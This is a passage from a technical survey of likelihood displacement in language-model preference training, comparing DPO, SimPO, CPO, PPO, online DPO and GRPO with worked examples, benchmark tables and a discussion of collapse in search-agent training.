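Both responses become less likely when the ratio is below the band and more likely when it is above. In the SimPO example, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the dispreferred gradient is twice as large as the preferred one, so the band runs from 1.5 to 2.67. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. SimPO's ratio is 2 with response lengths of 100 and 200, which is the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. With the lengths swapped, its ratio is 0.5. The band narrows as the gradients become more similar. At $\rho=0.99$ it runs from 1.98 to 2.02, and small fluctuations between batches can push a loss outside it.

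Chen and colleagues tracked this ratio during training on UltraFeedback. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, DPO and IPO often fell below the band, and both likelihoods declined. SimPO stayed closer to the band in the smaller model, with mixed results, but often dropped below it in the larger one, where the preferred likelihood declined too. CPO tended to reach the upper edge or go beyond it, and both likelihoods rose. The formula for its weight ratio explains this. With an SFT term of weight $\lambda$, the ratio is

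$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)}$$

where $d$ is the margin without the reference model. As that margin grows, the contrastive push fades and the SFT term takes over.

The falls were more pronounced in Pythia-2.8B, which Chen and colleagues link to the model's larger size. But they also used a learning rate about 170 times higher and trained only small sets of added parameters instead of the whole network, so model size may not be the cause. In the same model, DDRO, another loss that scores the two responses separately, often left the band, so separate scoring allows the intended movement but doesn't ensure it.

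Their remedy, reward calibration, moves the weight ratio toward the centre of the band, where it equals $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$. Yuan and colleagues' proposed training rule uses the same ratio. At each step, the method

1. estimates the two gradient norms from the output layer or the last trainable layers,
2. smooths the estimates over recent steps,
3. multiplies the preferred weight by a correction factor and divides the dispreferred weight by it.

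The factor is the square root of the target ratio divided by the current one. In the DPO example, it is $\sqrt2$, so the weights become 1.41 and 0.71. The preferred log-probability then rises by 0.35 instead of falling by 0.5, and the dispreferred one falls by 0.71 instead of 2.5. The value of the loss doesn't change. Training took about 3% longer on Mistral-7B.

With calibration, the likelihood of the preferred response more often held steady or rose while that of the dispreferred response fell. The effect on benchmark scores was less consistent. The table shows scores without and with calibration, averaged over four benchmarks for Pythia and six for the other models.

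| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.9 → 28.8 | 24.3 → 36.4 | 44.8 → 45.3 |
| SimPO | 26.5 → 28.8 | 36.4 → 36.4 | 45.5 → 45.8 |
| CPO | 29.2 → 29.5 | 35.9 → 36.3 | 45.3 → 45.3 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.3 → 28.7 | 36.4 → 36.3 | 43.7 → 45.1 |
| DDRO | 29.6 → 28.3 | 16.5 → 36.3 | 45.3 → 45.2 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is poor evidence about ordinary displacement. The model scored 36.1 before preference training, and an uncalibrated run with two passes through the data scored 36.8, so the one-pass run had failed in some unusual way. The one-pass run's scores on three benchmarks were identical to those of the failed DDRO run, yet it solved as many grade-school maths problems as the successful runs. This suggests a breakdown in how the model answered certain kinds of question, or a fault in the evaluation, more than a gradual loss of likelihood.

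The Pythia results are better evidence that rebalancing can help, since both DPO and SimPO gained about two points. In a separate test of open-ended answers judged by DeepSeek V3.2, the calibrated DPO version of Pythia-2.8B had a win rate of 70.6% against the baseline. For SimPO on Mistral-7B, calibration moved the likelihoods closer to the intended pattern but changed the average benchmark score by only 0.01.

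## Does on-policy RLHF with PPO lower preferred responses too?

All the losses so far train on fixed responses, while proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a model on responses it has just generated. PPO still has a negative gradient, because it lowers the probability of samples that score worse than expected. It can also lower the probability of a preferred response, but in the ideal case this happens because higher-scoring responses become more likely, so the average reward still rises.

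### How PPO trains a language model

RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,\kappa_\theta(x,y)\right],\qquad \kappa_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and the average of the log-ratio $\kappa_\theta$ is the KL penalty. The expectation runs over the model's own responses, whereas DPO averages over a dataset.

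PPO works in rounds:

1. The current model, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$, generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response. The score enters only at the last token, while the penalty applies at every token, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) note in *From r to Q*.
3. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come at each point in a response. The difference between the outcome and this prediction gives each token an advantage $\hat A$, which is positive if the response turned out better than expected.
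4. The model takes one or more gradient steps on these samples, then discards them and generates new ones.

Advantages are relative to an expectation, so some are negative even when every response gets a positive score. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups PPO with DPO and IPO as methods with a negative gradient. It also includes REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm that uses each sample for a single step.

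PPO limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A\cdot\text{clip}(\rho)\right],\qquad \text{clip}(\rho)=\begin{cases}\min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A\ge 0\\ \max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A<0\end{cases}$$

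A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If a token starts with a probability of 0.50 and has a negative advantage, PPO pushes that probability down until it reaches 0.40. Below that, the clipped term is constant, so this sample contributes no gradient.

### The exact optimum lowers many good responses

If the model can assign any probabilities to responses, the policy that maximizes $J$ is the one in DPO's derivation. It changes each response's log-probability from the reference model's value by $r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, so a response loses probability exactly when its reward is below $\beta\log Z(x)$. This threshold is never lower than the average reward of the reference model's responses. It is close to that average when $\beta$ is large, and it approaches the highest reward among responses the reference model can produce as $\beta$ goes to zero. A preferred response can therefore lose probability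 even when its reward is higher than the rejected response's.

For example, take $\beta=1$ and a prompt with three possible responses. The table gives the optimum for two possible rewards for the third response, which is not in the preference pair.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum if the third scores 3 | Optimum if the third scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.232 |
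| Dispreferred | 0 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.085 |
| Third | 3 or 0 | 0.80 | 0.977 | 0.683 |

When the third response scores 3, the threshold is 2.80, and the preferred response's probability falls to about a sixth of its reference value. The average reward rises from 2.5 to 2.95, so this is benign displacement under the definition for reinforcement learning. When the third response scores 0, the threshold is 0.16, and the preferred response's probability more than doubles.

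The margin between the preferred and dispreferred responses is 1 nat at both optima, so the DPO loss on this pair is the same. The RLHF objective distinguishes them because it also includes the third response's reward.

Preferred responses in real datasets are often not the best available. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. GPT-4 chose the model's answer in 57% of cases and the dataset's in 22%. For many of these prompts, a good training method might well make the dataset's preferred response less likely.

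Rafailov and colleagues give a more general reason to expect a fall. For any trained model $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The KL divergence between two different models is always positive, so responses sampled from the reference model lose log-probability on average whenever training changes the model. In the example where the third response scores 3, the average change is −0.30, even though the most common response gains log-probability. The paper uses this identity to explain DPO, but the identity doesn't depend on the loss function, so it also applies to PPO.

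The identity applies to preferred responses only if they resemble samples from the reference model. Developers often create that resemblance by first running SFT on the preferred responses. In the paper's DPO runs on TL;DR with Pythia-2.8B, the likelihoods of both preferred and dispreferred responses declined after SFT. Without SFT, the likelihoods showed little trend, and preferred responses stayed above their starting likelihood.

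Tajwar and colleagues object that the match is never exact in practice, yet preferred likelihoods often fall anyway, so other factors must contribute. The identity also equates the average fall with the distance the model has moved, but it doesn't explain why the model moves that far.

### One step can lower a correct answer

The optimum describes the end of training, but a correct answer can also lose probability in the first step. Return to the answers A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Suppose A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while C and D earn 0. The expected reward $\bar r$ is then 0.85. With free logits, the exact gradient of the expected reward is

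$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The last column of the table gives the first-order change in log-probability for a step of size 1.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Push on logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | +0.090 | +0.037 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | +0.038 | −0.015 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | −0.085 | −0.138 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | −0.043 | −0.095 |

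The step raises B's logit but lowers its probability. The model samples A more than twice as often as B, so A's logit gets a larger push. An answer gains probability only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average of all the pushes, which is 0.053 here. Expected reward still rises, from 0.850 to 0.868, because A gains more than B loses.

On average, B falls because of normalization combined with how often the model samples each answer, not because the negative gradient pushes C and D down. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, because the average gradient of a model's log-probabilities over its own samples is zero. With a baseline of zero, the rewards are 1 and 0, so no sample gets a downward push, but the expected step and B's fall stay the same. Baselines do matter in an actual batch, where the sampled frequencies differ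 from the model's probabilities.

Tajwar and colleagues call this kind of behaviour mode-seeking, meaning that training quickly concentrates probability on some of the high-reward responses instead of making all of them more likely. SFT on good responses spreads probability more evenly over the responses in its data.

The KL penalty can later raise B's probability again. Its gradient is zero at the start, when the model and the reference are identical, but the penalty grows as they diverge. At the exact optimum for $\beta=1$, A has a probability of 0.66 and B has 0.28, so both correct answers end above their starting values. Whether B counts as displaced therefore depends on when training stops. Without the penalty, A's lead over B would keep growing as long as any incorrect answers remained.

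### Why DPO on fixed pairs lacks the same guarantee

A sufficiently small step along the exact gradient of an objective cannot reduce that objective. For the expected reward, the first-order change is

$$\Delta\bar r\approx\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta\bar r\|^2\ge0$$

This holds with shared parameters too. If a correct answer loses probability, changes elsewhere must more than compensate for the lost reward.

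A small DPO step has a corresponding guarantee, but only that the average DPO loss on the dataset falls. Responses outside the dataset contribute nothing to that loss. In the earlier example with a trainable hidden embedding, a step that preferred B to C halved B's probability. If B is the only correct answer, this step also halves the expected reward while reducing the DPO loss. A small step of exact policy gradient on the same parameters would raise B's probability, because that probability would be the expected reward.

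Xu and colleagues prove that any solution RLHF with PPO finds also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some minimizers of the DPO loss are not solutions PPO could find. They prove the second claim with an example in which the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A model that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, because it gives the second response zero probability. PPO could not reach this model, because the KL penalty rules out any response that the reference model never gives.

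The proof idealizes both methods by assuming that PPO reaches the exact optimum and that the model can represent any set of probabilities. It also assumes that the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. If that reference probability were small but positive, the response's probability under PPO would depend on its reward.

The two methods also need to share an optimum for DPO to inherit any property of RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that they do so only under a condition on the reference model. Let $\delta$ be a model's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the dispreferred one, and let $\Delta r$ be the difference between their true rewards. The RLHF optimum has

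$$\delta^*=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

$\delta$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. If the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 10 nats, a reward difference of 0.5 with $\beta=0.1$ moves $\delta$ from −10 to −5, so the optimal policy still favours the dispreferred response. Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if $\delta^*$, the value of $\delta$ at the optimum, is positive for every pair in the dataset. They also show that a model can improve its DPO loss while continuing to favour the dispreferred response.

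Their second point is sound, but the "if and only if" looks too strong. The equation for $\delta^*$ holds whether the result is positive or negative. With unlimited data from judges who chose between the two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss would also reach its minimum at −5, so both methods would produce the same wrong ranking.

The equivalence fails when the comparisons leave out responses that the model can give, because those responses can gain probability without affecting the DPO loss. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) claims more broadly that DPO's target distribution is not the KL-regularized optimum in the original DPO derivation.

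### What holds the negative gradient back in PPO

Improbable responses rarely appear in the samples, so on average PPO barely pushes them down. In the exact gradient, the push on an answer's logit is proportional to the answer's probability. In the example, an incorrect answer with a probability of 0.10 gets a downward push of 0.085, but one with a probability of $10^{-5}$ would get a push of less than $10^{-5}$. NPO and unlikelihood training also weaken the push on improbable responses, but they do so through a weight in the loss.

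This fading holds only on average. If the model samples a very unlikely token and the response scores badly, the update pushes that token down at full strength, and the squeezing effect can move probability to the most likely tokens. Rare sampling also affects good responses. A preferred response with a log-probability of −250 will practically never be sampled, so PPO cannot push it up directly. Its probability changes only through normalization and shared parameters, and PPO may not correct a fall.

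Clipping limits how far PPO pushes down a token's probability within a batch, but the limit resets with each new batch. With a 20% limit, a token that falls to its limit in ten consecutive batches goes from a probability of 0.50 to about 0.05. The limit also applies to each token separately, so a 100-token response can lose 22 nats in one batch, becoming about five billion times less probable, without any token falling by more than 20%. Gradients from other samples can still push a token past its limit, because clipping removes only that token's own gradient. If the model takes one gradient step per batch, clipping does nothing, since $\rho$ is still 1 when the gradient is computed.

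Some indirect evidence suggests that clipping matters when training reuses samples. Tajwar and colleagues trained models to write short responses and varied the number of updates on each sample. PPO did about as well with eight updates as with one. A method that trained on the best of several samples, without clipping, improved with two updates but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its filtering of outdated samples. The experiment measured response length, so it doesn't show how much clipping protected the likelihood of any particular response.

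On-policy training also scores the responses that gain probability. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the loss did not penalize the rise of "Yes". In on-policy training, the model would soon have generated "Yes" often. A low score from the reward model would then have given "Yes" a negative advantage, and the next updates would have lowered its probability. Probability can still move to a bad response under PPO, but it is less likely to stay there if the reward is accurate.

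The KL penalty supports this correction, but it does little to protect preferred responses. If a model stops giving a response that had a reference probability of 0.001 and shares that probability among the others in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.001. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 0.5 produces a divergence of about 6.2. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing unlikely text from becoming common than at keeping a particular response from disappearing.

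### When the reward model is wrong

The main objection to this account is that PPO optimizes a learned reward, and the reward model may be wrong about the responses that gain probability. In the example with three responses, suppose the reward model gives the third a score of 3 but its true reward is 0. PPO's optimum still gives that response a probability of 0.977. The measured reward rises from 2.5 to 2.95, while the true reward falls from 0.10 to 0.017. Although PPO has optimized its objective correctly, the displacement is catastrophic because the preferred response has lost probability to a worse one.

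A small $\beta$ makes such errors more serious. Scoring one response too high by $e$ multiplies its odds against any other response by $\exp(e/\beta)$ under the optimal policy. With $\beta=0.1$ and an error of 1, that factor is about 22,000.

Xu and colleagues attribute the problems of both PPO and DPO to narrow coverage in the preference data. PPO can exploit the reward model's errors, while DPO can directly favour responses outside that data.

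Xu and colleagues compare the two kinds of failure in a small synthetic experiment with eight prompts, eight possible responses and one correct response per prompt. The dataset covers only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high values to some uncovered responses, but PPO still assigned them low probabilities and learned the correct ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the explicit KL penalty. PPO can sample all eight responses often, which is impossible with real text. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can resist reward errors, but not how often it does.

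### Comparing the training dynamics

A direct test would record the log-probabilities of a fixed set of preferred responses before and after PPO, then compare the changes with those under DPO. None of the comparisons discussed here does this for a language model. They cover likelihoods under DPO, the direction of training updates, and the quality of the final answers.

Tajwar and colleagues tracked held-out preferred responses under DPO and got opposite results in two settings. Pythia-1.4B, trained on AlpacaFarm, lost probability on both preferred and dispreferred responses. Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, gained probability on preferred responses and lost it on dispreferred ones. SFT on the preferred responses raised the probability of both kinds in both settings. They suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs are easier to separate because the responses often come from models of different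 ability, and that the larger model has more capacity to separate them. Because the two runs differ in both model and data, we can't tell which mattered more. The Mistral run does show that a negative gradient doesn't always lower the probability of preferred responses, even in offline DPO.

In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the updates of DPO and PPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with each method, then used each finished model to answer questions from HH-RLHF. At the saved training steps, they computed the inner product between the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the negative log-likelihood of those final answers. A positive value means that the training step made the finished model's answers more likely.

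Under DPO, the value stayed positive throughout training, but the source of the progress changed. At first, the positive term, which acts on preferred responses, moved the model toward its final answers, while the negative term, which acts on dispreferred responses, moved it away from them. From about step 3,500, both terms moved the model toward its final answers. After about step 5,500, the positive term moved it away from them.

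This reversal fits likelihood displacement. Late in training, raising the probability of preferred responses no longer made the model's eventual answers more likely, but lowering the probability of dispreferred responses did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative term moved probability to other likely text through the squeezing effect, though they don't test this by measuring where the probability went.

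Under PPO, the total stayed close to zero and slightly negative. The positive term consistently moved the model toward its final answers, and the negative term consistently opposed it. The negative gradient therefore did not determine the final answers in PPO, although it seems to have done so late in DPO. Wang and colleagues interpret it as keeping the model exploring. However, each method has its own final answers, which are not the dataset's preferred responses, so a term that raises the probability of the final answers could still lower the probability of the preferred responses.

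Wang and colleagues divided PPO's tokens into three groups by the absolute value of their advantages. The group with the largest values had negative advantages on average, and removing it made the final model worse. Periodically weakening the negative updates by a small amount improved results, but larger reductions risked overfitting to responses that happened to score well early. An on-policy negative gradient can therefore work against the answers a model ends up giving and still improve them.

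### DPO on freshly sampled pairs

DPO and PPO differ in both loss and data. Online DPO separates the two by keeping the DPO loss but sampling both responses from the current model and ranking them with a reward model.

The expected first step of online DPO can be worked out for answers that are either correct or incorrect. Suppose the model samples two answers independently and discards the pair if both earn the same reward. A correct answer $i$ then appears as the preferred response with probability $2p_i(1-\bar r)$, and an incorrect one appears as the dispreferred response with probability $2p_i\bar r$. At the start, every pair has the same DPO weight, $\beta/2$, so the expected step is

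$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i 2p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(i)=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\bar r$$

This is the policy gradient multiplied by $\beta$. A small first step of DPO on fresh samples therefore raises the expected reward, as a policy-gradient step does. In the four-answer example, B still loses probability, but only because A gains more. The exact match ends once the margins differ, because DPO then weights some pairs more than others. The match returns whenever developers replace the reference model with the current one and draw new pairs.

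Sampling the pairs only once, from the initial model, does not preserve this property. Tajwar and colleagues tested this on artificial responses, each ten tokens long, with a vocabulary of 100 tokens. They sampled both the preferred and the dispreferred responses from the reference model and trained offline with IPO. With few prompts, the preferred responses gained probability and the dispreferred ones lost it. With many prompts, both lost probability to responses outside the data. The pairs were on-policy when training began but became outdated as the model changed.

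In the same artificial setting, the online version of IPO learned faster than the offline version and reached a higher reward. Tajwar and colleagues also trained language models on rewards for response length. Online DPO did better than both offline DPO and PPO when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely gave. When the reward favoured responses of typical length, all methods did about equally well. These experiments change the source of the pairs while keeping the loss, so they are good evidence that fresh data help. However, they measured reward and length, not the likelihood of preferred responses.

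Xu and colleagues compared PPO with offline and iterative DPO on real tasks. Each round of iterative DPO generates new responses, labels them with a reward model or by testing them, and uses the latest model as the reference. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset labelled for both safety and helpfulness, and on HH-RLHF. The last column gives the share of programming-contest problems in CodeContest that Code Llama 34B solved.

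| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness score | HH-RLHF reward | Contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1% | −2.12 | 0.532 | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.611 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 0.678 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 0.718 | 22.4% |

The offline DPO result for safety depended heavily on the data. DPO on a model with SFT on general instructions reached a safety rate of only 55.4%. Additional SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. This resembles Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tend to cause displacement. But removing the pairs of safe responses also lowered the helpfulness score from +2.46 to −2.86, so those pairs contained useful information.

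In the closest comparison of data sources, both runs used DPO and started from the model with additional SFT. One round on the fixed dataset gave a safety rate of 71.8%, while one round on newly generated responses gave 86.7%. The gain may come partly from the labels, because a reward model labelled the new pairs, whereas the fixed dataset came with its own labels. Helpfulness also fell, from −1.62 to −3.22.

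The programming results are the strongest sign of a harmful shift under offline DPO. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass the model solved no problems and produced many meaningless fragments of code. This fits catastrophic displacement, but without measured likelihoods it could also be a more general breakdown. Iterative DPO did not fail completely but still did much worse than SFT.

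PPO's better results depend on its training settings as well as on-policy sampling. On APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO with small batches reduced Code Llama 34B's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back up to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the current one raised it to 44.4%. Iterative DPO, whose programs were judged with the same test cases, scored 34.2%. But when all five of the starting model's attempts at a problem failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the preferred response, so on the hardest problems iterative DPO still trained partly on programs that the model would rarely have written itself.

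## Group-based reinforcement learning: correct answers that fail to gain

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, replaces PPO's critic with a comparison among several answers to the same question. Whenever the answers differ in reward, the update is meant to raise the probability of the correct ones, yet some barely gain probability and others lose it.

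### How GRPO scores a group

For each question, the current model generates a group of answers, often eight. In mathematics, an automatic check gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which then enters PPO's clipped loss.

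| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total push in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |

The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude, so a wrong answer to an easy question gets a strong downward push. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

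The upward and downward pushes in a group always balance. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that with these rewards GRPO amounts to preference optimization between a group of correct answers and a group of wrong ones. As with a DPO pair, the softmax terms cancel wherever all the answers share a context.

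### A weaker condition than displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues introduced the term lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ if training improves the objective but

$$\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)+\epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon\ge0$. With $\epsilon=0$, this is the condition for likelihood displacement in DPO. With a positive $\epsilon$, it also covers answers that gain a little. If $\epsilon$ were 0.5, for example, an answer that became 60% more probable would still count.

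The definition doesn't fix $\epsilon$, so a count of affected answers means little unless it separates falls from small gains. A small gain isn't necessarily a problem, because one training step changes a model only slightly, and a model can become more accurate by producing new correct answers instead of repeating old ones.

### How wrong answers hold correct ones back

Wrong answers often contain correct steps. In one of Deng, Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer lists the primes and the odd numbers correctly up to 27, leaves out 29 and arrives at 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives the same negative advantage to the correct list of primes as to the final mistake.

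Suppose that six of eight answers are correct, and that both wrong answers and three of the correct ones begin with the same correct list of primes. The advantages of these five answers sum to $3\times0.58-2\times1.73=-1.73$, so the update makes the list less likely. This limits any gain in the probability of the three correct answers that begin with it.

Some of this is due to chance. With separate logits for every context, the exact policy gradient lowers a step's probability only if answers containing it succeed less often than the average answer from that point. The effects of lucky and unlucky groups therefore cancel out over many samples. Shared parameters can spread the downward push even when the wording and context differ, and Deng, Ren and colleagues analyse this effect.

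They extend the theorem behind the CHES score to groups. Let $a^+$ and $a^-$ be the sizes of the positive and negative advantages, and let $h$ again be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts a token. Correct answer $i$ gains less as the following score rises:

$$a^-\sum_{k}\sum_{j,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h^+_{i,k},h^-_{j,k'}\rangle\;-\;a^+\sum_{k}\sum_{i',k''}\alpha^+_{k,k''}\langle h^+_{i,k},h^+_{i',k''}\rangle$$

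The left-hand sum covers the tokens of the wrong answers, and the right-hand sum covers the tokens of all correct answers, including answer $i$. Correct answers therefore raise one another's likelihood, while wrong answers with similar hidden embeddings usually limit that increase.

The coefficient $\alpha$ compares the model's prediction errors at two positions. If both positions contain the same token, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then $\alpha$ is at least $(1-p)(1-q)$. This lower bound is 0.01 if both probabilities are 0.9, but 0.64 if both are 0.2. Shared tokens that the model predicts with high probability therefore have little influence, while those it predicts with low probability have much more.

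The proof ignores clipping and treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters. It also assumes that all answers start with different tokens, although both the correct and the wrong answer in the primes example begin with "To determine". The score therefore needs to be tested in experiments. Deng, Ren and colleagues ranked 57 competition questions by this score and compared the top ten with the ten whose correct answers gained least after one update. The two lists shared half their questions, compared with 17.5% for a random ranking. With another model and 47 other questions, the overlap was 60%, compared with 21.3% for a random ranking.

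### One update with and without negative gradients

To isolate the effect of the negative gradient, Deng, Ren and colleagues used three small models: Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH dataset, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. For each question they

1. generated eight answers and kept the question only if some were correct and some wrong,
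2. applied one GRPO update,
3. measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers,
4. reset the model and repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero.

GRPO raised the probability of correct answers only slightly for many questions. In the DeepSeek model, the correct answers to a significant share of questions became less likely on average. Without the negative gradients, the gains were several times larger for many of the questions whose correct answers had gained least.

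The exceptions came mostly from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the correct answers to some questions gained more probability with the negative gradients than without them. This is possible because lowering the probability of one answer can raise the probability of a correct one.

Gains were smallest on questions whose wrong answers were nearly correct or had the right result in the wrong format. In one case, the DeepSeek model reached the right answer several times but kept checking its work until it hit the length limit, so the response counted as wrong.

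This comparison is good evidence that negative gradients reduce the gains of particular correct answers. But it measures the same answers that the update trained on, so it isn't surprising that they gain more without negative gradients. Over a full training run, removing negative gradients made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B slightly worse. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 39.8% with positive advantages only and 41.1% with GRPO.

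### Weakening the penalty on selected tokens

Deng, Ren and colleagues' remedy, called negative token hidden reward (NTHR), weakens the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that do most to hold correct answers back. It works on one group at a time:

1. Score each token in a wrong answer by its part of the left-hand sum above, added up over all the correct answers.
2. Compute the average score of each correct answer's own tokens in the same way, and take the lowest average as a threshold.
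3. Multiply the negative advantage of every token above the threshold by a factor $\eta$ below 1.

In training, $\eta=2\,|0.5-p|$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. The selected tokens therefore get no penalty when half the answers are correct, and half the usual penalty when six of eight are correct. In the primes example, the selected tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

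On every question, NTHR raised the likelihood of correct answers more than GRPO did after a single update. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped much less. The table shows average scores on the five benchmarks after full training. DeepScaleR is a harder set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
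| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR had the higher average in every row, but the differences often depend on a few problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, most of the 0.8-point gain comes from solving one more of the 30 AIME problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the whole gain comes from solving five more AMC problems. NTHR's benefit for the likelihood of correct answers is therefore much clearer than its benefit for accuracy.

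The choice of tokens also seems to matter. When Deng, Ren and colleagues applied $\eta$ to every token in the wrong answers, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell to 40.0%, below that of ordinary GRPO.

### Collapse in search agents

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, go further and claim that lazy likelihood displacement causes training to collapse in models that use a search engine. They studied Search-R1, a system in which a model writes a query, reads the retrieved passages, searches again if necessary and then answers. Only the model's own text enters the loss, but the passages remain in its context. Earlier researchers had found that GRPO often collapsed in this setting, while PPO was more stable.

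In a run with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training went through three phases:

| Phase | Likelihood of correct responses | Reward | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about step 60 | Nearly constant | Rising | Stable |
| Steps 60 to 120 | Slowly falling | Rising | Stable |
| After about step 120 | Falling sharply | Starts to fall | Growing rapidly until collapse |

Deng, Li and colleagues explain the acceleration as a "death spiral". As the model becomes less confident, the coefficients $\alpha$ grow, so wrong responses have more influence on correct ones. This further lowers the likelihood of the correct responses and makes the model even less confident. Lower confidence also makes correct responses raise one another's likelihood more, so the argument holds only if the wrong responses have the larger effect. In support, they report that after step 80 the wrong responses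 were consistently less likely than the correct ones.

Search makes correct and wrong responses unusually similar. In one example, two responses to a question about a rugby final had nearly the same plan, query and passages, but one ended with "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other with "North Queensland". By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalized those good searches along with the wrong answers. The first query and the text before it lost likelihood faster than the text after the search.

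The order of events alone is weak evidence that falling likelihood causes collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and it equals the negative of the average log-probability of the model's own samples. If the tracked responses were new at each step, their falling likelihood and the rising entropy would be largely the same observation. Testing single updates avoids this problem because it measures the same responses before and after each update. Between steps 120 and 140, the correct responses lost probability on more than half of the questions tested.

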